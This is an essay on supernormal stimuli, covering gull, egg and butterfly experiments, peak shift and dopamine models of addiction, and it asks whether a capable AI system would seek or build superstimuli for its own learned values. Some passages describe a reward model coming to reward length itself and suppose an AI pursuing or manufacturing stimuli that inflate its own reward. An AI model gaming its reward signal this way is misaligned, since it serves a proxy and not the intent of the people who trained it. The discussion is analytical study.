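# Supernormal stimuli: how artificial inputs capture evolved and learned drives, and whether AI systems would seek their own

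## What supernormal stimuli are and the question they raise about AI

A supernormal stimulus, or superstimulus, is an input that triggers a response more strongly than the natural stimulus that shaped the response. In the usual example, a songbird that lays small, pale blue eggs speckled with grey leaves them to sit on a giant plaster dummy, bright blue with black polka dots. The psychologist Deirdre Barrett, in *Supernormal Stimuli*, credits the finding to the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen, who also coined the term. She told the book site Rorotoko that the dummies were so large that the birds kept sliding off and hopping back on. The colouring may have mattered less than this example suggests, since the gulls in the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* responded to an egg's size and shape and hardly at all to its colour or dots.

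The bird has a drive to incubate. A drive is a standing tendency to pursue a kind of thing, such as food, sex or social approval. The bird sits in response to a cue, a feature such as roundness or size. The cue normally indicates a live egg with the bird's own chick inside. In a natural nest the two occur together, so a bird that follows the cue gets the chick. The shaping range of a response is the range of inputs that an animal, a person or a machine met while the response was forming, whether through evolution, learning during life or the training of a network. For the bird's response, that range is the limited variety of eggs its ancestors met, and the plaster egg lies outside it.

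### Why responses attach to cues

An animal can recognise a fertile egg or a rival male only through light, sound, chemicals and touch. Selection favours animals that respond to whichever combination of these accompanies the useful or dangerous thing often enough to be worth acting on. In *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, Tinbergen (1948) reviewed experiments on fish, birds, lizards and insects and concluded that an animal responding innately reacts to only a few features of a situation and ignores the rest. An English robin defending its territory will attack a tuft of red breast feathers but not a complete stuffed young robin, whose breast is spotted brown. Male sticklebacks attack crude models with red undersides much more fiercely than lifelike ones without the red.

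An animal can respond to a crude imitation even when its senses are good enough to distinguish it from the real thing. The digger wasp, which hunts bees, can smell one from a metre away. Yet a hunting wasp flies past a hidden bee less than five centimetres away, because at that stage of the hunt it responds only to moving objects about the size of a bee, even a stone swinging on a thread. It checks the scent afterwards, once it is hovering nearby.

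Such a simple test makes sense within the shaping range. If nearly everything red-breasted that enters a robin's territory is another robin, a more elaborate test would save the bird very few mistakes. But selection acts only on what happens, so it puts no direct pressure on how a robin would respond to an object that no robin has ever met. That response could be weak, absent, or stronger than any response to something in nature.

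Learned responses can be misdirected in the same way as evolved ones. The philosopher Nathan Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, points out that an animal can acquire its way of recognising a mate, a predator or a meal through evolution or experience. A young jackdaw learns what a mate looks like from whoever rears it. In the wild that is a jackdaw, so the method works. A jackdaw reared by a human grows up to court humans, though not the person who raised it. Nothing in the bird has malfunctioned, because resemblance to whoever fed it was a good sign of its own species for as long as jackdaws did the feeding.

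Tinbergen argued that learned responses depend on many more features at once than innate ones do. His best evidence came from Alfred Seitz's experiments with a cichlid fish. A male that Seitz reared alone would court a silvery ball, but males that grew up among their own kind courted only live females, and Seitz never managed to build a dummy that deceived them. Tinbergen called the evidence for the general rule scanty. If the rule holds even roughly, anything that learned its responses from varied examples, whether a person or a network, should be harder to fool than a robin with a crude exaggeration, though not necessarily with an elaborate one.

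A cue can mislead an organism without being exaggerated. Cofnas describes marine bacteria that carry tiny magnets and follow the Earth's field. In the northern hemisphere the field leads them down, away from oxygen-rich surface water that is bad for them. A northern bacterium moved to the southern hemisphere swims up, because the field there has ordinary strength but no longer points it in the right direction. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* describes water insects that lay their eggs on roads and buildings, where the eggs die, because those surfaces reflect polarised light more strongly than a stream does. In this case the cue is stronger than it is in nature, so the road is a superstimulus in the full sense.

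Biologists use a broader term, evolutionary trap, that covers both the insects and the bacteria. *Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk* applies it to any case in which a change in the environment makes a once-useful response to a cue harmful. *Evolution of the polycrisis* observes that researchers who study people mostly use the term evolutionary mismatch. Under Cofnas's definition, a mismatch can be harmless or even welcome. For example, mice in a world without cats are better off, even though their escape responses no longer serve their function. "Supernormal" likewise describes the strength of a response, whether or not the response is harmful.

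### From animals to people

Barrett's *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010) extended the idea from laboratory animals to most of modern life. She argues that human instincts for food, sex and defending territory evolved on the savannah and have not kept pace with what people now manufacture. Sugary drinks and French fries exaggerate the tastes that once led people to scarce calories. Pornography imitates the look of a willing partner. Television supplies laughter and company, and toys with huge eyes draw on the impulse to look after babies. She also applies the argument to war, with its diatribes about menacing enemies, and to the atomic bomb. In her account, animals meet supernormal stimuli mostly when an experimenter builds them, whereas people build their own. *Playing on our instincts* (Harvard Gazette, 2010) adds that an animal that escapes from the laboratory returns to natural stimuli, while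 people have nowhere comparable to escape to. That overstates the difference, since the insects on the road were not in a laboratory, but no other species makes these things in such quantity.

In *Curb Your Darwinism*, a review of Barrett's book, Marshall Poe accepted its main point, that some human instincts fit modern life badly, but complained that it presented hypotheses as if they were findings. When hospital bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, researchers can observe both the trait and the environment that selected it, but for a human craving they have to infer the environment, about which they know rather little. In many cases, researchers also haven't found the neural machinery that would show an instinct to be built in.

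Even in birds, a signal that seems exaggerated can weaken the response it was expected to strengthen. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other species' nests, and earlier studies had suggested that a cuckoo chick's begging calls act as a superstimulus that makes the foster parents bring more food. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* tested this by playing recorded calls at the nests of barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts. The swallows did not feed more. Males fed less often when they heard any cuckoo calls, and females fed less when the calls came from cuckoos reared by the usual hosts.

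Each human case needs its own test, and the test has to match the definition of a supernormal stimulus. One of Barrett's better examples, the teddy bear, shows how demanding this is. Teddy bears have grown more babyish over the past century, with larger foreheads and shorter snouts. When researchers offered children a choice between bears with adult features and bears with infant features, four-year-olds took the adult-looking bear almost two and a half times as often as the other, while children of six to eight were three times as likely to take the babyish one. Barrett reads this as a nurturing response that very young children do not yet have, which is plausible. But the experiment, as she describes it, only compared toy bears with each other. To show that a babyish bear is supernormal, researchers would have to show that it draws out more nurturing than a baby does.

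Food raises a different difficulty. A person may keep eating crisps because they taste better than anything in an ancestral diet, or because they do little to reduce appetite, and only the first makes them a superstimulus in the sense used here. Extending the concept looks most justified where researchers can name the cue and measure the response, as with sweetness. It is least justified for something like the atomic bomb, where it is hard to say what natural object the bomb exaggerates.

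### How a language model acquires its dispositions

Evolution and individual learning are not the only processes that produce responses to cues. A neural network is a long calculation containing a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. To train it, engineers run it on examples, compute a single number, the loss, for how far its output is from what they wanted, and work out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. Then they move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

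new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss)

The gradient is the list of those slopes, one per weight, and η sets the size of the step. Gradient descent repeats this step over an enormous number of examples, leaving the network with whatever internal processing reduced the loss on them. Like selection, it puts no direct pressure on how the network responds to inputs that never came up.

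A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, starts by learning to predict the next word or fragment of a word in a huge body of text. Developers then train it on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers and say which they like better, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, commonly under the assumption that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

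1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so that equal scores mean even odds and a wide gap means near certainty. Further training then shifts the language model towards answers that score highly. Another stage uses task rewards, with no human judge in the loop: a program passes its tests or fails them, a sum comes out right or wrong, and training strengthens whatever the model did on the way to a success.

The resulting system has dispositions that work as values. It steers towards some outcomes and away from others, even in situations its trainers did not specify. For example, it keeps trying to get a program to run, declines certain requests, and picks one task over another when a user offers a choice. A learned value is something that a person or an AI system has learned to pursue for its own sake. The term does not imply that the system feels anything.

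Suppose the people comparing answers tend to prefer the longer one, because in the pairs they see it is usually more complete. Length is then a cue for completeness, and the reward model may come to score length itself. This mistake does little harm among answers of ordinary length. But a forty-page answer to a simple question lies outside the shaping range, and its score could be absurdly high. The comparison with animals fails in one respect, because developers who discover such an answer can widen the range by adding it to the next round of training, which nobody could do for the robin.

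### The question, and four behaviours it runs together

Humans evolved drives that respond to cues, and once they had the means, they filled shops and screens with stronger versions of those cues. This raises the question of whether a capable AI system would also seek or build superstimuli for its own learned values. Barrett's account gives reasons for either answer. She says the intelligence that lets people manufacture temptations also makes a human the only animal that can notice it is sitting on a plaster egg "and climb off". A more capable AI system would be better both at making superstimuli and at noticing and leaving them.

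The question is hard to answer because "going for a superstimulus" can mean four different things. The weakest is responding more strongly to a superstimulus when someone presents it. The robin and the stickleback do this, and it requires only a response that grows with the cue.

Returning to the superstimulus later also requires the first encounter to leave some trace, such as a memory or a habit. The songbird that slides off the dummy egg and hops back on isn't an example, because the egg was in front of it the whole time. A chatbot that keeps nothing from one conversation to the next cannot return in this sense, however strongly it responds, unless its developers give it a memory or train it further on what it did.

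Searching for a superstimulus that is not in view requires some representation of it and a preference for it over whatever else there is to do. Someone who drives to a shop for crisps at eleven at night is searching in this sense, while emptying a bowl of crisps at a party is only a response to food that is already there.

Building a supernormal stimulus for oneself requires knowing which features drive one's own response and how to produce more of them. Humans build superstimuli as a species, but the individuals who build them mostly do so for other people, for money, so the human record is less direct evidence than Barrett's remark about people building their own suggests. *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* mentions that chocolate producers have tuned their recipes for maximal effect, but their customers eat the result. The suburban lawn is a closer example of building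 one for oneself, because the householder who spreads the fertiliser also enjoys the view. Cofnas, drawing on earlier work by Barrett, treats the lawn as an exaggeration of the open green country that people evolved to like. His evidence is that children who had never visited a savannah picked it from photographs of various landscapes as the best place to live or visit. That supports a taste for savannahs, but the idea that a lawn appeals even more is a guess.

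Evidence for one of the four is therefore weak evidence for the next. An experiment in which a model ranks an artificial image above every natural one would show that the model responds to the image, but not whether it would make an effort to get another if free to choose. The four also need not occur in order, since a system that knew its own values well and could search through possible inputs might build a superstimulus without ever having met one. Whether it would do so depends largely on whether it has learned to value the cue itself or what the cue indicates. A person who wants nourishment and knows that sweetness is only a sign of it has a reason to pass up sweets, while someone who wants sweetness itself may well start making them if able to.

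## Why a response can be strongest outside the range that shaped it

A herring gull chick gets its first meals by pecking at its parent's bill, which prompts the parent to regurgitate food. The bill is yellow, with a red patch near the tip of the lower half. Chicks peck this way soon after hatching, before they have had much chance to learn, so the response is useful for testing which features trigger it. In the 1930s the ornithologist Friedrich Goethe showed newborn chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with a natural bill and one whose red patch he had painted yellow. According to Tinbergen, two chicks fresh from the nest pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other. Chicks also pecked at cherries and red rubber soles.

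Tinbergen then tried cardboard heads of many shapes and colours. In 1950 he and his colleague Perdeck reported that chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, even though it hardly resembles a gull. The gull chick became a textbook case of the supernormal stimulus, although textbooks describe the experiments as tidier than they were.

### A correction that the retellings left out

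In a 1947 experiment, chicks saw model heads with yellow bills and patches of various colours. Tinbergen expected them to peck most at the red patch, but in the results he published the following year, they pecked more at a black one. He later argued that the red model had appeared more often than any of the others, giving the chicks more time to lose interest in it, and he adjusted the numbers to allow for this. Later still, he stopped mentioning the adjustment and described an experiment he had never carried out, in which every model had appeared equally often.

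Carel ten Cate, a biologist at Leiden, where Tinbergen had worked, could trace these changes because a summary of the original data had survived there. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten Cate's, suspects that the material reached him in a set of drawers from Tinbergen's office. Students on one of ten Cate's courses then suggested repeating the work.

*Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) repeated the experiment with replicas of the original models. When the chicks saw the red patch more often than the others, as they had in Tinbergen's experiment, red did not come first, and their interest in it fell off disproportionately. When they saw all the models equally often, red came first and the other models kept the same order as before. Tinbergen had guessed right about the preference and about why his data failed to show it, but he should not have presented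 a guess as a result.

Acronym Required's *Gulled?* (2009) asks whether any of this matters, given that the theory survived. It matters at least for what students learn. Macmillan's textbook page *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment* calls the red dot "necessary" for pecking. That is wrong, since Goethe's chicks pecked 26 times at a bill without a red dot and Tinbergen's own chicks preferred a black dot. A red patch makes pecking more likely, and so do several other things.

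The repeat tested the colour of a patch on an otherwise ordinary head, so it supports a preference for something real gulls have. It did not test the more surprising claim that chicks prefer a striped rod to a gull, and Tinbergen and Perdeck had published no statistical test of that claim.

### Testing the red rod again

In *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, Ross-Smith (2009) compared how often chicks pecked at three models. The species is a close relative of the herring gull and breeds on Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel. Thirty-one incubator-hatched chicks, on average a day old, saw a flat card model of an adult's head in profile, a card model of the head from below, and a striped red rod three millimetres thick. In 30 seconds they pecked the rod 21.7 times on average, the profile 17.1 times and the underside 16.2 times. The rod is therefore supernormal,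 drawing about a quarter more pecks than the profile.

The view from below was included to test Tinbergen and Perdeck's own explanation. They thought that a newly hatched chick crouching under its parent sees the bill from beneath, where the red patch looks long and narrow, and that the rod exaggerates this view. If so, chicks should have responded more to the underside than to the profile, but they didn't. The explanation also cannot account for the supernormal responses of chicks from several gull species whose parents have no red patch.

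Ross-Smith then tested the rod's features separately with a new group of 22 chicks. A plain model head drew 10.4 pecks and the rod drew 20.9. Doubling the length of the plain head's bill added 0.6 pecks, and making the bill as thin as the rod added 0.1. Swapping the colours to give the head a red bill and a yellow patch added 3.5, and adding three white stripes added 6.7. The four gains total 10.9, very close to the 10.5-peck difference between the rod and the plain head.

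Tinbergen had described this kind of addition in other animals and called it heterogeneous summation. Male grayling butterflies chase passing females, but they rarely chase a white paper butterfly that glides. Painting it dark increases the chases about as much as making it flutter does. The animal responds to the total, largely regardless of which features contribute to it. This is one way a response can peak outside the range that shaped it. If each feature adds to the response and the animal doesn't check whether the combination is plausible, a model can combine features that no real parent has together. The rod's most powerful feature, its white stripes, does not occur on any gull's bill.

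Adding more of the rod's features does not keep increasing the response, however. Ross-Smith also gave 22 more chicks models with three of the rod's four features. These chicks pecked at almost everything, including the plain head, which drew 20.1 pecks against 22.0 for the rod, a difference well within chance. Ross-Smith suggests that a model with enough of the rod's features brings chicks close to their maximum response, which would explain the pecking at the three-feature models but not at the plain head. Tinbergen's warning about highly motivated animals may fit better. They respond to good and bad dummies alike, so the experimenter wrongly concludes that the animals cannot tell the dummies apart. Either way, the rod's advantage is real but modest, and it can disappear from one batch of chicks to the next.

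There is also some doubt about what the rod exaggerates. Young chicks eat worms and small fish, many of them reddish, thin and ringed or scaled. Ross-Smith cites experiments by Conover and Miller in which chicks made peeping calls at model heads but stayed fairly quiet in front of rods, even while pecking hard at them. Those chicks may have taken the rod for food, not a parent. Ross-Smith favours this reading but cannot rule out that the rod merely happens to excite the chick's visual system. If the food reading is right, the best-known superstimulus is partly a decent imitation of a worm, and comparing it with a bill makes the chick's preference seem stranger than it is.

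### Eggs, wings and crests

Egg experiments avoid this ambiguity, because a gull that rolls an object into its nest and sits on it is clearly treating it as an egg. Over twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974, Tinbergen's former pupil Gerard Baerends, R. H. Drent and their Groningen group offered herring gulls pairs of artificial eggs and recorded which one each gull retrieved (Ruwet, 1999, *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*).

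The dummy eggs ranged from half to twice the length of a real egg, and the bigger the dummy, the more likely a gull was to retrieve it. The gulls also showed a weaker preference for the normal size. Baerends and Drent's group attributed this to fear, because the gulls behaved as if the largest dummies alarmed them.

Colour and speckling mattered as well as size, and more than the short account by the University of Groningen suggests. The gulls took green dummies most readily, then brown, yellow, blue and red, even though brown was close to the most common colour of real eggs. They also preferred many small, dark speckles on a light background. These preferences added up much as the chicks' did, and the gulls clearly preferred a green dummy one and a half times normal size, with dense dark speckling, to real eggs. They did so even though dummies built to imitate real eggs as closely as possible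 did worse than real eggs, for reasons nobody has adequately explained.

In his earlier tests, Tinbergen had found that gulls accepted blue, yellow, black and white eggs equally well but threw out red ones. When he put a red wooden egg of normal size and shape in a nest, the gull repeatedly started to sit down, then stopped and pecked at the egg. If it managed to settle, it stayed, because it could then feel the egg but no longer see it. An object can provoke two responses at once, so exaggerating a feature strengthens the intended response only if it does not also trigger a competing one.

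Movement can be supernormal as well. Male silver-washed fritillaries, a species of woodland butterfly, respond to the flashing pattern of a female's wings. Ross-Smith cites a 1958 study by Magnus in which speeding up the flashes made the pattern more attractive than a real female's. She also gives an example of a preference for a feature that the species lacks. The least auklet, a small seabird, has no crest, though some related species do, and females prefer males that an experimenter has fitted with one.

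### Peak shift

The responses described so far are largely inborn. Learning can produce the same result within a single animal's life, through an effect called peak shift, and in this case we can see how. In an experiment published in 1959, Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at light of one colour but not for pecking at light of a slightly different colour. When he then showed them a range of colours, they pecked most at a third colour, which had never earned them food and was further from the unrewarded colour than the rewarded one was.

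The usual explanation begins with generalisation, the tendency to respond to things that resemble what one has learned about. An animal that gets food for responding to a tone of 1,000 hertz will respond a little less at 990 and even less at 980. If responding to another tone brings no food, the animal learns to hold back, most strongly at that tone and less on either side. Its response to any tone depends on the tendency to respond minus the tendency to hold back.

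To work an example, put the rewarded stimulus at 0 on some scale and the unrewarded one at 1. Let attraction be a bell curve of width 1 centred at 0, and let avoidance be a bell curve of the same width, half as high, centred at 1. The net response to a stimulus x is then

net response = e^(−x²/2) − ½ e^(−(x−1)²/2)

| Stimulus | Attraction | Avoidance | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
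| −0.29 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 0 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 1 (unrewarded) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

The net response peaks near −0.29. The reason is visible in the slopes of the two curves. At 0 the attraction curve is at its top, so it is flat, and a small step to the left loses almost no attraction. But the avoidance curve is steep there, and the same step escapes a good deal of avoidance. Moving left pays until the two slopes are equal, which happens where

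x = ½ (x − 1) e^(x − ½)

and this gives x ≈ −0.29. Beyond that point, the animal loses more attraction than it sheds avoidance.

The effect in this example is also limited. The peak response is only about 6 per cent stronger than the response to the rewarded stimulus, and the response at −1 is well below both. The training stimuli must be close together to produce much of a shift. With the unrewarded stimulus at 2, the peak moves only to about −0.11, and with it at 3, to about −0.02, too little for any experiment to detect. A rat that has learned to respond at 1,000 hertz but not at 950 should therefore show a shift, while one that has learned to tell 1,000 from 500 should not.

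The subtraction model explains where the response peaks, but not any extra vigour. Its highest net value, 0.74, is lower than the 1.00 that attraction would give if the animal had never learned to avoid anything.

Something similar may happen outside the laboratory in birds that, like jackdaws, learn what a mate looks like. Ross-Smith cites work by ten Cate and others in which this learning makes birds prefer exaggerated versions of their parents' features. For example, an animal that has learned to tell the sexes apart could come to prefer mates that look less like its own sex than any it has met.

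### When selection corrects only one side

*A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli* (Staddon, 1975) gives an evolutionary version of the argument, in which natural selection takes the place of the trainer. If an animal's ancestors had fewer offspring when they responded to stimuli that differed from the useful one in one direction, selection weakened the response to those stimuli. Selection did not weaken the response in the other direction if the ancestors never met such stimuli, because they had no chance to make mistakes there.

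If the objects a gull could mistake for its eggs were mostly smaller than an egg, such as pebbles and bits of shell, gulls that brooded them would have left fewer chicks. Egg-shaped objects larger than an egg would rarely have appeared beside the nest, so a gull that followed the rule "the bigger the better" would have done as well as one that recognized the exact size of its eggs. The preference for giant eggs would then be a side effect of a rule that worked for the objects gulls actually encountered, even if brooding a giant egg was never an advantage.

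This account is appealing because it would explain why animals so often prefer things bigger or brighter than natural ones, but it is easy to apply after the fact. Someone who knows that gulls like large eggs can think of small objects their ancestors should have avoided, and if gulls had liked small eggs, it would have been just as easy to think of large objects to avoid. A fair test would use the mistakes a species is known to make in the wild to predict the direction of its preference. For instance, birds that need to tell their own eggs from foreign ones should prefer a narrower range of eggs than herring gulls, which have little need to do so.

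Simulations show that the mechanism can work. Ross-Smith describes simple neural network models by Arak and Enquist, in which a system adapted to a small set of signals develops preferences for signals it has never met. These preferences arise by accident in the receiver's nervous system and stay hidden until it meets a signal that satisfies them. If the sender gains from a stronger response, its descendants may then evolve traits that match the preference, such as a long tail or a bright patch.

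A rival explanation is that the preference carries over from another part of the animal's life. Females of several fish species prefer red mates, even in species whose males are not red, and red foods often contain carotenoids, pigments that animals need and cannot make. If a taste for red food spilled over into courtship, the preference could have arisen even if choosing a less red mate had never been a mistake. The gull chick's preference for a striped rod seems closer to this than to Staddon's case. Adult bills have no stripes, so the rod's stripes do not exaggerate any feature on which bills vary.

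Ross-Smith offers two reasons why gulls haven't evolved striped bills, despite chicks' strong hidden preference for them. A chick that pecked at a striped bill without stopping would waste energy and might be slow to turn to the food once it arrived. The red patch also shows a mate what condition the bird is in, because its colour depends on carotenoids, and white stripes would not provide that information. The natural stimulus is a compromise among several demands, while an experimenter's rod only has to make chicks peck.

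### When responding keeps rising and when it falls off

The pigeons preferred a colour close to the one they knew, while the gulls kept preferring larger eggs, well beyond the size of any they had laid. *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed experiments on insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including humans, and traced this difference to the kind of change the experimenter makes to the stimulus.

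Some changes to a stimulus rearrange stimulation without altering its total amount. A shift from green light to yellow, or from one pitch to another, excites some sensory cells less and others more. The response to such changes follows a bell curve that peaks near familiar stimuli, and the peak is not much higher than the response to those stimuli. The worked example, with its gain of 6 per cent, is of this kind. Other changes alter the total amount, as when a light gets brighter or a sound louder. The response then often keeps rising, and some new stimuli draw a much stronger response than any familiar one. Ghirlanda (2002) argues that this difference is already present in the sense organs, before any learning or judgement. An egg's size probably acts like intensity, since a larger egg covers more of the gull's view.

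The review also found the same patterns in learned and inherited responses, and no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation. This is a strong reason to expect superstimuli wherever a system has learned to favour one thing over a similar one, whether or not evolution shaped that preference. The unified view tends to obscure a distinction that Ross-Smith draws: peak shift can only exaggerate an existing feature, whereas an inborn bias may favour a new one, such as a crest on a crestless bird.

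Even a response that increases with intensity has a limit. Black-headed gulls carry empty eggshells away from the nest after a chick hatches, and Tinbergen, Broekhuysen and colleagues (1962), in *Egg Shell Removal By the Black-Headed Gull, Larus Ridibundus L*, found that very large model shells frightened the birds, which interfered with removal. The gull chicks on Flat Holm responded best to rods 3 to 4.5 millimetres thick. They responded least to 1-millimetre rods, and less to 10- and 12-millimetre rods than to the 4.5-millimetre rod. When Ross-Smith offered three stripes of different widths, most chicks preferred 3 millimetres to 6.

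The direction of a preference can also be hard to guess. In *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura*, chicks pecked more at a red beak with a black tip, which adults have in winter, than at the plain red beak their parents have in the breeding season. A longer or thinner bill, the obvious way to exaggerate a gull's head, had little effect on Ross-Smith's chicks. Most exaggerations fail, so finding one that works means trying many. Later researchers used computers for this search, optimising images to excite brain cells and artificial networks.

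Experience changes the response too, sometimes within hours. Ross-Smith concluded that newly hatched chicks will peck at many kinds of things and quickly adjust to what they meet, which helps them learn what their parents and food look like. Repetition weakens the response, as it did with the red patch that Tinbergen showed too often. But experience does not always lead an animal back to the natural stimulus. After Baerends and Drent's group made gulls incubate peculiar dummies, the birds came to prefer retrieving those dummies, unless the dummies went against a strong inborn preference.

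## How reward learning turns a strong stimulus into a compulsion

A gull responds strongly to a giant dummy egg, rolling it into its nest and sitting on it, but it doesn't search the shore for more or go without food to get them. For a stimulus to become a compulsion, the animal has to expect it, act on signs that it is near, and keep pursuing it even as that takes more effort or sacrifice. Researchers usually attribute this shift to learning, and in particular to the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected.

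*Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) illustrates the idea with a soda machine. If the machine delivers two cans for the price of one, the buyer becomes more willing to use it again. If it delivers none, the buyer becomes less willing. If it delivers one, the prediction error is zero, so the buyer still enjoys the drink but learns nothing new about the machine.

### Why the value of an ordinary reward settles

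The standard theory comes from computer science. It gives every situation a value V, the total reward the learner expects from there on, with later rewards counting for less. When the learner moves from one situation to the next, it computes the error

d = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward that has just arrived and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts what is still to come. It then corrects its estimate by a fraction of the error, the learning rate η:

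new V(now) = old V(now) + η × d

Suppose a lever delivers food worth 1, nothing of value follows, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first press gives an error of 1 and raises the lever's value to 0.1. The second gives an error of 0.9 and raises it to 0.19. After 20 presses the value is 0.88, and it continues to approach 1 without passing it. The food is still worth 1, but the learner now expects nearly all of that, so the remaining error barely raises the value.

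The term V(next) explains why animals start to seek things out. If a tone always comes before food, the tone raises the learner's expectations before any food has arrived. This rise produces an error at the tone, which gives value to whatever came before the tone, and so on backwards. In this way a long chain of actions can acquire value from a reward at the end.

Dopamine cells in the midbrain behave much as this equation predicts. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* describes recordings from macaques that Schultz, Dayan and Montague published in 1997. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine cells fired more when an unexpected reward or a cue for one appeared, fired less when an expected reward did not arrive, and kept firing at the same rate when a fully expected reward arrived.

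An effect called blocking offers a better test of whether dopamine causes learning than recordings alone, which cannot show this. Once a rat has learned that a tone predicts sugar, it learns little about a visual signal added to the tone, because it already expects the sugar and there is no error to learn from. Keiflin and Janak (2015), in *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction*, describe how Steinberg and colleagues overcame blocking in 2013 by making rats' dopamine cells sensitive to light and switching them on while the rats drank the sugar they expected. Those rats later went to the sugar port when the visual signal appeared alone. Rats that had received the same stimulation between trials showed little sign of having learned about the signal.

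*Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes a similar experiment in monkeys that came close to adding to the reward directly. Researchers followed one picture with juice and another with the same juice plus optical stimulation of dopamine cells. The cells began to respond more strongly to the second picture, and over 20 to 25 repetitions the monkeys came to prefer it.

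### A surge that prediction cannot cancel

Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, regardless of what the user expects. Keiflin and Janak report that a rat's dopamine response to food fades as the food becomes predictable, while its response to cocaine persists long after the rat has learned the task. The cocaine response is the same whether the rat or the experimenter delivers the dose.

In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), Redish worked out what such a surge would do to a learner that treats dopamine as its error signal. He changed the rule so that

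d = the larger of [r + γV(next) − V(now) + D] and D

where D is the drug's surge. Learning can cancel the ordinary part of the error, but the total never falls below D.

Suppose a drug has an ordinary reward of 1 and a surge of 0.5, and the learning rate is still 0.1. The first dose gives an error of 1.5 and raises the drug's value to 0.15. The error then shrinks as the value rises, and the eleventh dose takes the value just past 1. After that, the error stays at 0.5, so every further dose adds 0.05 to the value, without limit.

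| Rewards so far | Value of food | Value of drug if the surge is simply added | Value of drug under Redish's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 11 | 0.69 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 1.32 | 1.48 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.49 | 2.98 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 5.48 |

The drug's value grows without limit only because Redish assumed that the error can never fall below D, however much reward is expected. The third column is included to make this clear, because if the surge only added 0.5 to each error, the drug would act like an ordinary reward of 1.5 and its value would settle at 1.5.

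Redish's simulated learner chooses between options in proportion to their values. With the numbers above, it would choose the drug over a familiar food reward about half the time after 11 doses and about 85 per cent of the time after 100. As the drug's value grows, a given rise in price matters less, so it should put off a new user more than an experienced one. The surge does not have to be large. Redish's simulations of choice used one only a fortieth the size of the ordinary reward, so early use depended on the reward and the surge became the main influence slowly. Even then, the learner could choose a large enough alternative over the drug. Redish thought this might explain why clinics have partial success when they offer cocaine users vouchers for staying off the drug.

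He thought it "highly unlikely" that the value really grows forever, since the brain compensates for repeated doses. When he made dopamine 1 per cent less effective with each dose, the simulated learner behaved much as before, but the values stayed finite.

### Tests of the model

If cocaine always produces a prediction error, it should not show blocking, in which already having one reliable signal for a reward keeps an animal from learning about a second. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this prediction in 2007 and found that rats do show blocking with cocaine, as they do with food. Redish acknowledges that the prediction was wrong.

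A second prediction of Redish's model failed in 2010. Marks and colleagues trained rats on two levers that delivered equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. In the model, even a small dose adds value, so the remaining lever should have become more attractive.

Dezfouli and colleagues tried to fix the model by assuming that long-term use raises the level of reward the brain treats as normal (*A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction*, 2009). A dose must then exceed a higher level to count as better than expected. With that change, the model predicts blocking with cocaine.

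Another defence is that cocaine was the wrong drug to test. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, point out that cocaine slows the removal of dopamine and can quieten the cells that release it, whereas nicotine makes them fire in bursts. Keiflin and Janak cite a recording from awake rats in which cocaine also increased bursts, so the contrast may not be that clear. Jaffe and colleagues gave rats either food or nicotine and measured the share of their lever presses that switched on the second signal. With food, the share was 69 per cent in rats free to learn about that signal and fell to 59 per cent, through blocking, in rats for which an earlier signal already predicted the food. With nicotine, the shares were 55 and 57 per cent.

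Redish treats this study as support for his model, at least in the rats that responded most to nicotine, but the support is weak. The difference between food and nicotine was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Neither nicotine group clearly learned about the second signal, and blocking cannot be shown without such learning. The strong responders did seem to learn about it, but there were only seven.

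Three rat experiments in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* challenge the model's basic assumption that dopamine adds value to the signals that precede it. The researchers switched on dopamine cells while rats were learning which events go together. The rats learned what the earlier signals led to, but those signals did not gain value. If dopamine generally works this way, the user of a drug that releases it would learn unusually well what leads to the drug. That could still be dangerous, but it is a different process from raising a stored value with every dose.

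The best-supported part of Redish's 2004 model is its prediction that in experienced animals dopamine rises at the cue and again at the drug. Later recordings found both rises, though in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, one of the main regions that receive dopamine. The model's claim that a drug's learned value keeps growing may describe only a minority of users, since most animals and people who take drugs never lose control of their use. Redish now regards addiction as a symptom with several possible causes. Someone may overvalue a drug, discount the future steeply, act out of habit, or believe something false, such as that smoking makes teenagers attractive.

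### Wanting something without liking it

The equations contain no term for pleasure. V guides choice, and Redish noted in his 2004 paper that it is closer to wanting something (being driven to get it) than to liking it (enjoying it once one has it). The distinction comes from the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, who at first believed, like most of their colleagues, that dopamine produced pleasure.

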